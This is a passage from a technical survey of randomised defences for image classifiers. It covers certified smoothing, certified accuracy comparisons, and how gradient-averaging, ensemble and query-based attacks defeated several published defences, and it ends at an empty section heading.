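Smoothing can also be made deterministic by counting every case instead of sampling at random. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi developed this derandomised smoothing in 2020 against attackers who cover part of an image with a patch. The base classifier receives only a narrow vertical band of the image and votes once for each position of the band. On a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, a band of four pixels has 32 positions if it can wrap around the edge. A patch five pixels wide touches at most eight of them.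 Each of these votes can switch from the winner to the runner-up, reducing the lead by two, so a lead of more than 16 votes is safe. The method takes 32 forward passes, and the certificate has no chance of error.

For attackers limited by the sum of all changes to an image (the ℓ1 distance), Levine and Feizi later found noise whose possible patterns a computer can also check one by one. Their proof requires the noise on each pixel to be uniform, but it doesn't require the noise on different pixels to be independent. A single random number, shifted by a fixed amount for each pixel, can therefore produce all the noise, and the software tries every value of that number. No such shortcut is known for Gaussian noise, which has far too many possible patterns to check.

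### Which approach certifies more?

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. On ImageNet, the smoothed networks of 2019 still have higher certified accuracies than the Lipschitz-bounded networks of 2025 and 2026:

| ℓ2 distance | Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | LipNeXt (2026) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
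| 0.42 | BRONet (2025) | 52.3% | 21.6% |
| 0.5 | Smoothed network (2019) | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | LipNeXt (2026) | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 1 | Smoothed network (2019) | 57% | 37% |

Only the last two rows have the same distance. But certified accuracy cannot rise as the distance grows, so the smoothed network's 49% at 0.5 means it would reach at least 49% at 0.14 and 0.42, which is higher than the other networks' results at those distances. Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 ImageNet images, so their result is uncertain by a few percentage points, but the differences between the networks are much larger. According to Hu and colleagues, later smoothing methods that remove the noise with a diffusion model before classifying do even better.

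On the smaller images of CIFAR-10, the order can be reversed, with LipNeXt ahead of smoothing. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) applied smoothing to Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. The best reached a certified accuracy of 79.8% at a distance of 0.03. LipNeXt reached 81.7% at 0.14, which is a harder test. The comparison is rough, because LipNeXt trained on additional computer-generated images (without them, it reached 73.2%) and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks are an unusual choice for smoothing.

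The two methods differ much more in how much computation they need. Smoothing takes 100,100 forward passes to certify an image, and a Lipschitz-bounded network takes one. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet images by the method of Cohen and colleagues at over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. It proposes training a second network to predict the outcome of the vote directly, then calibrating the predictions once so that the resulting radii hold with high probability. Guarantees from this kind of calibration normally apply on average over images like those used to calibrate, not to each image separately. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) made smoothing fast enough to test on a Raspberry Pi 4, a very small computer, and reports a certified accuracy of 82.7% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 distance of 1.

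Hu and colleagues also object that even an error rate of 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes many more samples. This objection looks weak, because lowering the permitted error from one in a thousand to one in a billion reduces the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify only from 3.8σ to 3.5σ. Three times as many samples would restore the original radius. The number of forward passes is a more serious drawback, at least where a system has to certify every input.

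### What the noise costs

A larger σ allows larger radii but hides more of the image. In the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, ordinary accuracy on ImageNet was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. But lowering the noise makes a given distance harder to certify. By the formula for the radius, certifying a distance of 1 with σ = 0.5 requires the base classifier to be right on Φ(2), or about 98%, of the noisy copies. With σ = 0.25, that distance is beyond the limit of 3.8σ, so 100,000 samples can't certify it for any network.

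Adding noise can stop a classifier from ever predicting a class. Filter C's spam range is 2 units wide. With σ = 1.5, just under half of the noisy copies of an email in the middle of the range stay inside it, and the fraction is smaller for emails elsewhere. The smoothed filter therefore never returns "spam". Better training can't prevent this if the class itself occupies such a narrow range.

The guarantee also depends on the choice of distance. Gaussian noise protects against all perturbations up to a given Euclidean length. Attackers are often limited instead by the largest change to any single value in the image (the ℓ∞ distance). Changing each of d values by r gives a Euclidean length of r√d, so a certified ℓ2 radius R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only

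R / √d.

A standard ImageNet picture has d = 150,528 values, and √d is about 388, so a certified ℓ2 radius of 1 allows every value to change by about two thirds of one brightness level out of 255. Allowing eight levels would take an ℓ2 radius of about 12. With 100,000 samples, that requires σ to be at least 3.2, which is more than three times the full range from black to white. The division by √d is needed because the worst f from the derivation can have its boundary perpendicular to a perturbation that changes every value equally.

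Uniform noise guarantees a smaller ℓ∞ radius than Gaussian noise. If the noise on each value is uniform between −1 and 1, the noisy copies fill a cube. Moving every value by r moves the cube, and the old and new cubes share a fraction (1 − r/2)^d of their volume. Only copies in the shared part are certain to keep their labels, so the vote is safe if this fraction is greater than 3/2 − p. For p = 0.9 and a CIFAR-10 image, r can be at most about 0.0003, compared with 0.013 for Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation. Avrim Blum and colleagues proved in 2020 that for any distribution to guarantee a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every possible base classifier, the noise on nearly all pixels must grow at least in proportion to √d.

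High resolution is not always a disadvantage. Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger version of the same picture remains recognisable under more noise. Enlarging a picture from 56 to 224 pixels on each side multiplies √d by four, but it also lets the picture tolerate about four times the noise, so the two effects cancel. The limit matters most when the extra pixels contain fine detail that the classifier needs.

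Other changes fall outside all of these distances. If shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel typically changes each of its 150,528 values by 0.1, the Euclidean length of the change is about 39, far beyond any radius in the table. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalises the theorem to other noise distributions, including noise that flips training labels at random to protect against an attacker who corrupts some of them. The defender still has to decide in advance which changes to protect against. A certificate also doesn't show that the label is correct, because a confidently wrong classifier can have a large certified radius, as Brau and colleagues note.

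### Noise that differs between pixels

Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, relax one part of the method by giving each pixel its own noise level. Pixels that matter for the label can get less noise and the background more. The proof takes one step. Dividing each value i of the image by its noise level σᵢ makes the noise equal in all directions, and the original theorem then applies to the rescaled image. With Gaussian noise, the label is safe for every perturbation δ with

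√( Σ (δᵢ/σᵢ)² ) < Φ⁻¹(p).

This region is a stretched ball. For an input of two values with noise levels of 0.25 and 1 and p = 0.9, it extends 0.32 in one direction and 1.28 in the other. The ordinary certified radius must hold in every direction, so it is only 0.32, set by the smallest noise level. Asymmetric noise increases this radius only if it raises p by enough to make up for the lower noise on some pixels.

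Hong and colleagues report certified accuracies up to 182.6% higher than those of earlier smoothing methods at large radii. This increase is relative, and the earlier methods certify few images at large radii, so a rise from 5% to 14% would be about this size. The result also depends on whether one counts the whole stretched region or only the ball inside it. The theorem applies when the noise levels stay fixed as the attacker changes the image, but if a network chooses them separately for each image, the altered image might receive different ones. Hong and colleagues argue that their certificates remain sound in this case.

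Because the smoothing theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, defenders can also smooth an ensemble. *CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) trains several networks, each with a different noise level, and certifies their weighted vote. The different noise levels are meant to make it harder for one perturbation to fool all the networks, which is also the aim of randomised ensembles. The paper reports higher certified accuracy on average than earlier methods, especially at larger radii. Each noisy copy has to pass through every network, so with five networks, certifying an image from 100,000 copies takes 500,000 forward passes.

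## How did randomised defences fare when they were attacked?

A certificate sets a lower limit on a classifier's accuracy under attack, but most randomised defences don't have one. Their designers instead attack the defences themselves and report the accuracy that remains. That figure is only an upper limit, because a better attack may find perturbations that the first one missed. For several well-known defences, later attacks lowered it to almost zero.

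### Two early defences

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) enlarged each 299 × 299-pixel photograph to a random size of up to 330 pixels, placed it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame of zeros, and passed the result to an ordinary network. There were 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. They tested the defence on ImageNet photographs that every undefended network labelled correctly. A strong iterative attack on one of these networks reduced its accuracy to 0%. With random resizing and padding, the same network labelled 96.9% of the altered photographs correctly.

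An attacker who knew about the resizing did better. Accuracy fell to 62.9% under an attack designed to fool 21 representative patterns at once, and to 32.8% under a cruder one-step attack with a budget of ten brightness levels (out of 255). Xie and colleagues considered an attack on all 12,528 patterns "computationally impossible". Their defence, combined with an adversarially trained network, came second among 107 entries in a 2017 competition, where the network alone came 56th.

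In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018), Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues put the randomness inside the network. Each layer keeps a random selection of its activations, with larger ones more likely to be kept, then scales these up and sets the rest to zero. On CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 89.8% to 83.3%, but raised accuracy from 31.0% to 76.7% under an iterative attack limited to changes of four brightness levels.

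Accuracy fell to 50.8% when the attack ignored the pruning and used the gradients of the plain network, which should have caused concern. An attacker who knows the defence can use the same attack, so a competent white-box attack would have left accuracy at 50.8% at most. Dhillon and colleagues explained that attacks on the pruned network were noisier and took more computation. They also tried adding Gaussian noise to the weights or the activations, which did not help, and left open why pruning worked when other kinds of randomness didn't.

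### Averaging the gradient over the draws

The standard white-box attack on a neural network is projected gradient descent. It uses a smooth loss that rises as the network becomes less sure of the correct label. The gradient of this loss shows, for each pixel, whether a slight increase in brightness would raise or lower the loss. The attack moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings the image back within the budget if it has gone too far, and repeats.

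If the classifier is randomised, each gradient belongs to a single draw and may point the wrong way for the next one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, dealt with this by averaging. The gradient of an expected loss equals the expected gradient, so the attack can estimate it from k draws:

gradient of E[loss] ≈ (1/k) · (sum of the gradients from k draws).

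Expectation over transformation averages the gradient over many random draws. Suppose the true slope for one pixel is 1 and each draw adds noise with a standard deviation of 5. A single draw then gives the right direction only 58% of the time, while the average of 30 draws does so 86% of the time.

Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of stochastic pruning to 9% at a budget of about four brightness levels and to 0% at eight. The accuracy of random resizing fell from 32.8% to 0.0% at eight levels, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten draws. A third defence either dropped pixels at random and filled them in again, or rebuilt the picture from patches of clean images. Its accuracy, originally reported as over 60%, also fell to 0%.

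Athalye and colleagues improved the attacks in other ways besides averaging. Against pruning, both the original attack and theirs averaged ten draws per step, but the original moved one brightness level per step until it had used up the budget, so it took only four steps. They used at least 100 steps in all their attacks. They also fixed a numerical fault in which the defence sometimes divided by numbers close to zero, which made the gradients explode.

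"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from one 2018 conference, some randomised and some not. Seven relied on gradients that were noisy, missing or otherwise unusable to an attacker. The paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The best result on CIFAR-10 came from adversarial training, which produces a deterministic classifier. It kept an accuracy of 47% when attacks could change each pixel value by up to eight levels out of 255.

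### Too little randomness, or too much for the network

In 2022, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues asked in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* whether the averaging had been necessary. They first tested a defence that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of eight levels, an attack of ten steps with five draws each fooled the network every time, as did an attack of 50 steps with one draw each.

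They then repeated published attacks on five defences, using one draw per step and adjusting the number and size of the steps. Three of the five are the defences described above:

| Defence | Gradients per image, with averaging | Success | Gradients per image, one draw per step | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixel dropping or patching | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
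| Stochastic pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |

The simpler attack succeeded against the other two defences in 98.4% and 96.1% of cases. Gao and colleagues explain that a long attack already averages out the randomness over its steps. In the noisy-pixel example, about 579 of 1,000 single-draw steps go the right way and 421 go the wrong way. With steps of a tenth of a brightness level, the net movement is almost 16 levels, about twice the budget of eight.

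With more randomness, averaging gradients over several draws begins to help the attacker. Against Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, an attack using 1,000 steps with one draw each made the network return the attacker's chosen label for 34.8% of images. An attack using 100 steps with ten draws each, and so the same number of gradients, succeeded for 40.3%.

A designer might add more randomness, but a network trained on ordinary images does badly on heavily altered ones, so designers retrain it on images that have gone through the defence. This retraining makes the network less sensitive to the random changes. If it became completely insensitive to them, it would give the same answers and have the same weaknesses as it would without the defence.

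Gao and colleagues prove this trade-off for a simple task. An input x is a number drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on its label y, which is −1 or +1. The undefended classifier returns the sign of x. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. Retraining moves the classifier's threshold to allow for the shift of 1, and a majority vote over many draws then cancels the remaining noise. For σ = 1 and an attacker's budget of 0.5, their formulas give:

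| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Correct answers that survive the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 82% | 69% |
| Noise, no retraining | 71% | 86% | 61% |
| Noise and retraining | 76% | 84% | 64% |
| Noise, retraining and majority vote | 84% | 82% | 69% |

The theorem concerns the third column, which rises when noise is added and falls back as the classifier learns to handle it. The last column, like adversarial risk, also counts the inputs that the classifier got wrong before any attack, and by this measure the noise never helps. The apparent gain in robustness in the third column comes from excluding inputs that the classifier got wrong because of the noise.

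The same thing happened with real networks. Gao and colleagues used ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and a network with an ordinary accuracy of 96.9%. They tested up to six random image transformations in a row, and separately Gaussian noise of up to σ = 0.5, always taking a majority vote over 500 draws. Retraining on transformed images raised ordinary accuracy above 90%, but it also raised the attacker's success rate to nearly 100%. With noise of σ = 0.3 or more, attacks that aimed at a particular wrong label hardly ever worked before retraining and worked far more often afterwards. (The certificates of randomised smoothing are unaffected, since they hold for any base classifier.)

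### A barrage of transformations

Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) introduced BaRT in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*. It randomly selects several transformations, such as blurring, cropping, colour changes and compression, from a large pool and applies them in random order. They argued that many weak defences could combine into a strong one, and reported accuracy under attack up to 24 times that of earlier work.

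Some of these transformations have no usable gradient, so the designers had trained small networks to imitate them and used the networks' gradients in the attack. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT and found that the imitations were poor. Each output pixel of an imitation network depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the network could not reproduce a crop that moved part of the picture much further.

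On Imagenette (the same ten-class dataset) with a budget of 16 levels, BaRT had an accuracy of 88.1% without attack and 52.3% under the imitation-based attack. An attack that treated the transformations as doing nothing and used the plain network's gradient reduced accuracy to 36.5%, and one that used exact gradients wherever they existed reduced it to 25.2%.

Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best defence of this type. They took 33 transformations, replaced those without gradients with smooth versions, and used an automatic search to find the settings that gave the highest accuracy under attack. On Imagenette, the defence's accuracy was 70.8% under the usual averaged-gradient attack but 6.3% under their own attack.

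The new attack reduces the noise in three ways. It averages the network's raw scores over the draws before computing a loss, whereas the usual method computes a loss for each draw and then averages the losses. It gives more weight to the part of the gradient that flows through the network's shortcut connections, which varies less between draws. It also uses momentum to keep moving in directions that recent gradients have in common. Momentum alone reduced accuracy to 23%, and the other two changes without momentum reduced it to 51%.

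AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks for deterministic classifiers, did much worse and left accuracy at 85.5%. It usually stops attacking an image after the first misclassification. A randomised classifier may have made that mistake on just one random draw, and it often classifies the image correctly on the next.

For comparison, Sitawarin and colleagues also tested two deterministic networks with different forms of adversarial training:

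| Defence | Imagenette, 16 levels | CIFAR-10, 8 levels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Tuned random transformations | 6.3% | 29.9% |
| Tuned random transformations with adversarial training | 8.7% | 41.3% |
| Adversarial training, standard | 37.1% | 45.3% |
| Adversarial training, variant | 33.2% | 46.9% |

On CIFAR-10 the random transformations provide some protection, and adversarial training adds to it, but the deterministic networks are still more robust. Adversarial training needs strong attacks, but the attack on random transformations took more than 1,000 steps to reach its full effect, and Sitawarin and colleagues could run only 50 per training example. Training against a faster attack might therefore produce a better randomised network.

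### The dispute over randomised ensembles

A randomised ensemble has only a few members, so an attacker can average over all of them exactly and get a gradient with no sampling noise. Pinot and colleagues used this exact average to test the two-network mixture in *Randomization matters*. On CIFAR-10 they reported 55% accuracy under attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Under a second attack, which limits the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, the mixture reached 53%, 18 points above adversarial training.

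Dbouk and Shanbhag showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that even an exact average can mislead an attacker. Suppose that, in the coin toss between filters A and C, each filter has a smooth score that falls as an email approaches its nearest threshold. An attacker using Filter A's gradient would move the spam email at 5 down to 4.5, and one using Filter C's would move it up to 5.5. The two gradients cancel out when averaged, so the attack stays where it is and the mixture appears perfectly safe. But a full move in either direction gets the email through half the time.

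An attack that follows the averaged gradient can fail even when the classifiers' gradients only partly cancel. Suppose one classifier's boundary lies 0.9 to the right of an input, another's lies 0.9 above it, and the attacker can move the input by at most 1. The averaged gradient points diagonally, and a diagonal move of length 1 covers only 0.71 in each direction, so it crosses neither boundary. A move of the same length straight right or straight up would cross one. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, for linear classifiers, the averaged attack can fail to find an adversarial perturbation even when one exists.

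Ensembles are unusually hard to evaluate. According to the theory of mixtures, different perturbations should fool different members, and members with this property tend to have conflicting gradients. Training methods that push the members' gradients apart can therefore raise measured accuracy without making the ensemble more robust.

Their alternative attack, ARC, goes through the members one at a time, starting with the one the ensemble uses most. For each member, it adds enough of that member's best perturbation to fool the member, if the budget allows, and scales the result back to the budget. It keeps the change unless the ensemble's expected accuracy rises. For linear classifiers that all classify the original input correctly, ARC always finds a harmful perturbation if one exists.

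Dbouk and Shanbhag tested Pinot and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10 with five network designs. The mixtures were up to about 15 percentage points more accurate than a single adversarially trained network under the averaged attack, but less accurate than it under ARC. Another group independently defeated the method in the same year.

The bound on two-member mixtures already ruled out an accuracy above 50%, and the mixture's actual probabilities lower the limit further. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, the mixture used the second network, which an attacker can always fool, 10% of the time. Suppose the first network keeps the 42% of adversarial training. On those 42% of inputs, the attacker can still fool the second network, which leaves a 90% chance of a correct answer. On the other 58%, the attacker can fool the first network, which leaves at most 10%. The mixture's accuracy is then at most

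0.42 · 0.9 + 0.58 · 0.1 ≈ 44%.

In 2023, Dbouk and Shanbhag followed with BARRE, a method that adds networks one after another. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of eight levels, they report that its accuracy under attack is on a par with that of adversarial training and the best voting ensembles.

This claim is more modest than Pinot and colleagues', and more believable. A voting ensemble needs about four times the computation of a single network, and Dbouk and Shanbhag note that a larger adversarially trained network can match its robustness with similar computation. The main advantage of a randomised ensemble is still that it needs little computation, and there is little sign that it protects better than a good deterministic network.

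### Purification and a recent ensemble

Purification defences try to remove the perturbation before the classifier sees the image. PixelDefend, an early example, used a model of ordinary images to replace each input with a similar but more probable image. The PixelDefend paper reported an accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 and argued that attacking the whole system was impractical because gradients vanish over such a long computation. Athalye and colleagues ran the purifier as usual but computed the gradient as if it had returned its input unchanged, which is roughly true. Their attack reduced accuracy to 9%.

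Defense-GAN, which replaces an image of a handwritten digit with the closest one that a generator can produce, kept an accuracy of 55% under attack. Even this is doubtful evidence of robustness. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits among the generator's own outputs. A perfect version of the defence would leave these digits unchanged, so its accuracy would be 0%. The actual system finds the closest image only approximately, and its errors hindered the attack.

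Diffusion-based purification, introduced with DiffPure in 2022, adds random noise to the image and then removes it in many small steps with a diffusion model, the kind of model that generates pictures. An attacker therefore faces both a noisy gradient and a very long computation. Gao and colleagues count DiffPure among the defences that their analysis covers, but their main experiments do not include it, and they warn that a full evaluation would take substantial effort. They suggest that a defence could escape their trade-off if its randomness disturbed only adversarial inputs, as it would in a purifier that worked as intended. Testing whether a given purifier does this requires attacks that follow the gradient through the whole process, since the history of PixelDefend shows that high accuracy without such attacks is little evidence of robustness.

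Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, build an ensemble of classifiers that each use a subset of the input's features. A feature scores higher the more shuffling it lowers the original classifier's accuracy, and the less adding slight noise to it changes that accuracy. They train ten new classifiers, each on a set of high-scoring features with noise added to the training data, and use about a third of them, drawn at random, to answer each query.

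The test used 600 artificial data points with ten features each. The attacker could see only the labels, and searched for the decision boundary along straight lines. The attack always succeeded against the original classifier, but succeeded in only 32.5% of cases against the ensemble. Its success rate was 35.6% when the ensemble had no random draw and 51.5% when it had no feature selection, so most of the gain came from the deterministic part of the design. Only half of the 600 points counted as malicious, so the difference of three percentage points with and without the random draw could easily be chance.

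The attack also suited the defence. It relies on binary search, in which one misleading answer can send the attacker to the wrong half of the range, and it does not adapt to the randomness. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested real data or compared their system with other robust designs. A white-box attack on the ensemble, or a query attack that allowed for random answers, would be a much harder test.

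### How to recognise a noisy gradient

A secret coin toss between filters A and C stops the spam email at least half the time, however much computation the attacker uses. But if a defence only makes the gradient noisy, a perturbation that works still exists, and more computation will find it. Athalye and colleagues therefore reject claims of robustness that assume an artificially slow attacker. A defence doesn't improve robustness if an attack still succeeds but takes ten seconds instead of one.

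They list five signs that an attack is failing because of its gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not always succeed.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack misses.
- A larger budget does not increase the attacker's success.

In Dhillon and colleagues' results, the attack that ignored the pruning did better than the one that took it into account, which is close to the second sign. Attacks on BaRT also worked better when they ignored the transformations than when they imitated them.

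Later designers began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that their defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the list doesn't cover every case and isn't a conclusive test. Noise can weaken an attack without stopping it, so the attack can appear to be working and the classifier can appear fairly robust. Against the tuned transformations, for example, the usual attack lowered accuracy from 89% to 71%, but a better one lowered it to 6%.

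A more reliable approach is to increase the number of steps and the number of draws per step, separately, until accuracy stops falling. Sitawarin and colleagues also measured how much the gradient varied between draws, and found that the attacks with the least variation were the strongest. The evaluator should then test each finished perturbation on fresh draws, because it may have fitted the particular draws used to compute it. These checks are not enough for an ensemble, because its averaged gradient can be exact and still fail to point towards an adversarial example. The evaluator also has to attack each member individually, and can compare the result with what the members' own risks allow. For Pinot and colleagues' mixture, this comparison would have exposed the error without any new attack.

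## Does randomness help when the attacker can query and retry?

A query attacker has no gradients and must use the classifier's answers to work out how to change an input. Random noise in those answers can make this search harder. But the classifier draws new noise for each query, so even a mediocre perturbation that fails once may succeed on a later try.

### How noise hides the right direction

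Many services return a score for each label. Let f(x) be the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label, so that an attack succeeds once f falls below 0. To test a random direction u, the attacker moves the input a small step μ and compares two answers:

[ f(x + μu) − f(x) ] / μ.

A negative result means that u leads towards an error. Some attacks, such as NES, combine the results for many directions into an estimate of the gradient. Others keep a change if f falls and discard it otherwise. The Square attack, one of the strongest, does this with randomly placed square patches.

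Both methods depend on small differences. Suppose a step lowers f from 0.80 to 0.79, and the defence adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each answer. The noise in the difference is about seven times the real change, and the attacker misjudges the direction 44% of the time. Averaging 100 answers at each point reduces this to 8%, but takes 200 queries instead of two. A step ten times as large would also reduce it to 8%, using only two queries, if f kept falling at the same rate.

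Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, report that adding a little noise to the input neutralises most query attacks with hardly any loss of accuracy. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, reply that this overestimates how well small noise protects a classifier, because attackers can take larger steps when estimating the gradient. In one of their tests, NES, an attack that estimates gradients from queries, almost always succeeded once its steps were as large as the noise. However, steps that are too large give poor estimates of the gradient at the input itself.

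Qin and colleagues derive an upper bound on the number of queries that a gradient-estimating attack needs. The bound is proportional to (ν/μ + 0.71)², where ν is the size of the noise and μ is the size of the attacker's steps, so noise twice as large as the steps raises the bound almost 15-fold compared with no noise. This supports the intuition that noise slows these attacks, but it does not guarantee protection, because the attacker may need fewer queries than the upper bound.

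Their experiments give a better idea of the benefit. They allowed 10,000 queries per image and changes of up to 5% of the brightness range, and tuned each attack's step size and averaging to the defence. On CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Square attack succeeds | NES succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 98% | 99% |
| Noise | 93.6% | 88% | 95% |
| More noise, after fine-tuning on noisy images | 92.4% | 62% | 48% |
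| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 50% | 19% |
| Adversarial training and more noise | 87.4% | 27% | 16% |

Noise alone made these two attacks slower but only a little less successful. The average successful Square attack took about 760 queries instead of 140, and the average successful NES attack took about 840 instead of 470. Noise lowered the Square attack's success rate more when the defender combined it with adversarial training. Adversarial training also makes a network less sensitive to noise, so the defender can use more of it.

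When the total number of queries was fixed at 10,000, averaging repeated answers made the NES attack do slightly worse on ImageNet. With the same limit, averaging ten answers raised the Square attack's success from 70% to 88% on a smaller CIFAR-10 network. Qin and colleagues' conclusion that averaging gives attackers only limited help fits the NES result but not the Square result.

### Noise inside the network

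In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) add noise to a network's hidden activations instead of its input. They argue that noise in deeper layers can disturb the attacker more for the same loss of accuracy.

Their analysis treats the network as linear over small steps. Let r be the typical size of the noise in a score difference divided by the typical size of the real difference. The chance that the attacker misjudges a random step is then

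arctan(r) / π.

This is 25% when the two are equally large and 44% when the noise is five times as large. It never exceeds 50%, so each increase in the noise helps the defender less than the one before.

On ImageNet, 10,000 queries of the Square attack reduced the accuracy of an undefended VGG19 network from 74.2% to 0%. Its accuracy under attack was 17.8% with input noise and 22.2% with hidden noise, and each type of noise lowered its accuracy without an attack by about three points. DeiT, a transformer network, kept 67.2% accuracy under attack with input noise and 69.1% with hidden noise. The choice of network therefore made a much larger difference than where the noise was added.

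Averaging weakened this defence too. On CIFAR-10, VGG19 with hidden noise had an accuracy of 58.4% against 10,000 queries of the ordinary Square attack, but only 23.1% when the attacker used the same number of queries and averaged ten answers at a time. With input noise, averaging reduced accuracy from 27.1% to 3.2%.

Nguyen and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the classifier's average output on the altered image is wrong. Their figures therefore don't measure the risk from an attacker who needs only one wrong output.

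### Misleading scores instead of noisy ones

A defence can mislead the attacker's search without randomness. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that keeps the classifier's label but alters the scores. It chooses the new scores so that f appears to fall in a direction as different as possible from the true one. If a change to the input lowers the true f from 0.80 to 0.79, the altered scores might show a rise to 0.81. The same input always gets the same scores, so the attacker gains nothing by repeating a query and averaging the answers.

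Their theory starts from a randomised defence that returns the true scores with probability p and the misleading ones otherwise. In the analysis, p = 0 does best, so they dropped the random choice and always return the misleading scores.

On CIFAR-10, the Square attack succeeded within 1,000 queries on 99.4% of images when the classifier had no defence, 80.5% with input noise, 64.1% with noise on the scores and 30.7% with gradient confusion. Gradient confusion did not reduce ordinary accuracy, but it adds about 15% to the running time and distorts the scores more than the other defences do, which is a drawback for users who need reliable confidence scores.

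Javeri and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks on an ImageNet transformer. One averaged ten answers and succeeded on 24.0% of images, and the other reversed direction when it stopped making progress and succeeded on 30.1%. These results are not reassuring, because both attacks did worse than the ordinary Square attack, which succeeded on 33.8% in the version that limits the largest change to any value. An attack designed around the distortion itself could do much better.

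Gradient confusion also gives no protection against an attacker who uses only the predicted labels, since it leaves them unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues tested an earlier defence of this kind, AAA, against such an attack. On a CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under attack was 20.5% with no defence, 20.4% with AAA and 85.5% with input noise. Noise can change the labels near a decision boundary, where these attacks search.

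### Certification needs different settings

Attacks that use only labels often begin with a binary search for the boundary between a correctly classified image and a misclassified one. A single misleading label can make this search miss the boundary.

Randomised smoothing gives misleading answers near the boundary if it takes few samples. Suppose the base classifier correctly labels 55% of the noisy copies of an input. A single copy gives the wrong label 45% of the time, a majority vote of 101 copies about 16% of the time, and a vote of 10,000 practically never. A certificate needs a large vote, but a large vote also gives the attacker a clear boundary to search for.

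In *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) tested this with three label-only attacks on 200 ImageNet photographs, allowing up to 2,000 queries each. All three attacks needed larger perturbations when the defence took fewer samples. More noise hardly improved robustness, and it lowered accuracy by three points at a standard deviation of 0.05 and by twelve at 0.15. Certifying a large radius requires many samples and a lot of noise, so the best settings for certification are close to the worst for stopping these attacks.

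The attacks found perturbations at least 30 times as large as the certified radii. The certificates are still useful because they cover every possible attack, including ones by people who have the network, whereas Maho and colleagues tried three methods that the noise disrupted.

Taking fewer samples can also help the attacker. At the point where 55% of the copies get the correct label, a one-copy classifier hinders the binary search most, but each try has a 45% chance of success.

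### Retrying the same input

Lucas and colleagues call this weakness the "nag factor", after children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. If an input fools a randomised classifier with probability p on each independent draw, the chance that it succeeds at least once in N tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each try has an independent 10% chance of fooling the classifier, the attacker has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 tries. If the chance per try is 1%, reaching 90% takes about 230 tries. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the classifier or improve the input between tries.

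Suppose each of 1,000 images fools a randomised classifier 10% of the time. If the defender draws the randomness once and keeps it, about 100 of the images will fool the classifier on every try and the rest never will. If the classifier draws new randomness for each query, about 900 of the images will fool it at least once in 22 tries each.

The fixed version is at least as safe only on average, although Lucas and colleagues state that this holds for each input. The fixed draw misclassifies the same 100 images every time, whereas a fresh draw would usually classify any one of them correctly on the first try.

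They tested how retrying affects randomised smoothing, using ordinary CIFAR-10 images. They ran the base classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each image, grouped the answers into votes of various sizes, and calculated how often each image would get at least one wrong label over repeated tries. The randomised version loses accuracy with every further try, even with the usual 100 copies per vote. Their deterministic version reuses the same noise patterns, so its accuracy stays the same however often the attacker tries.

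### Did the randomness contribute anything?

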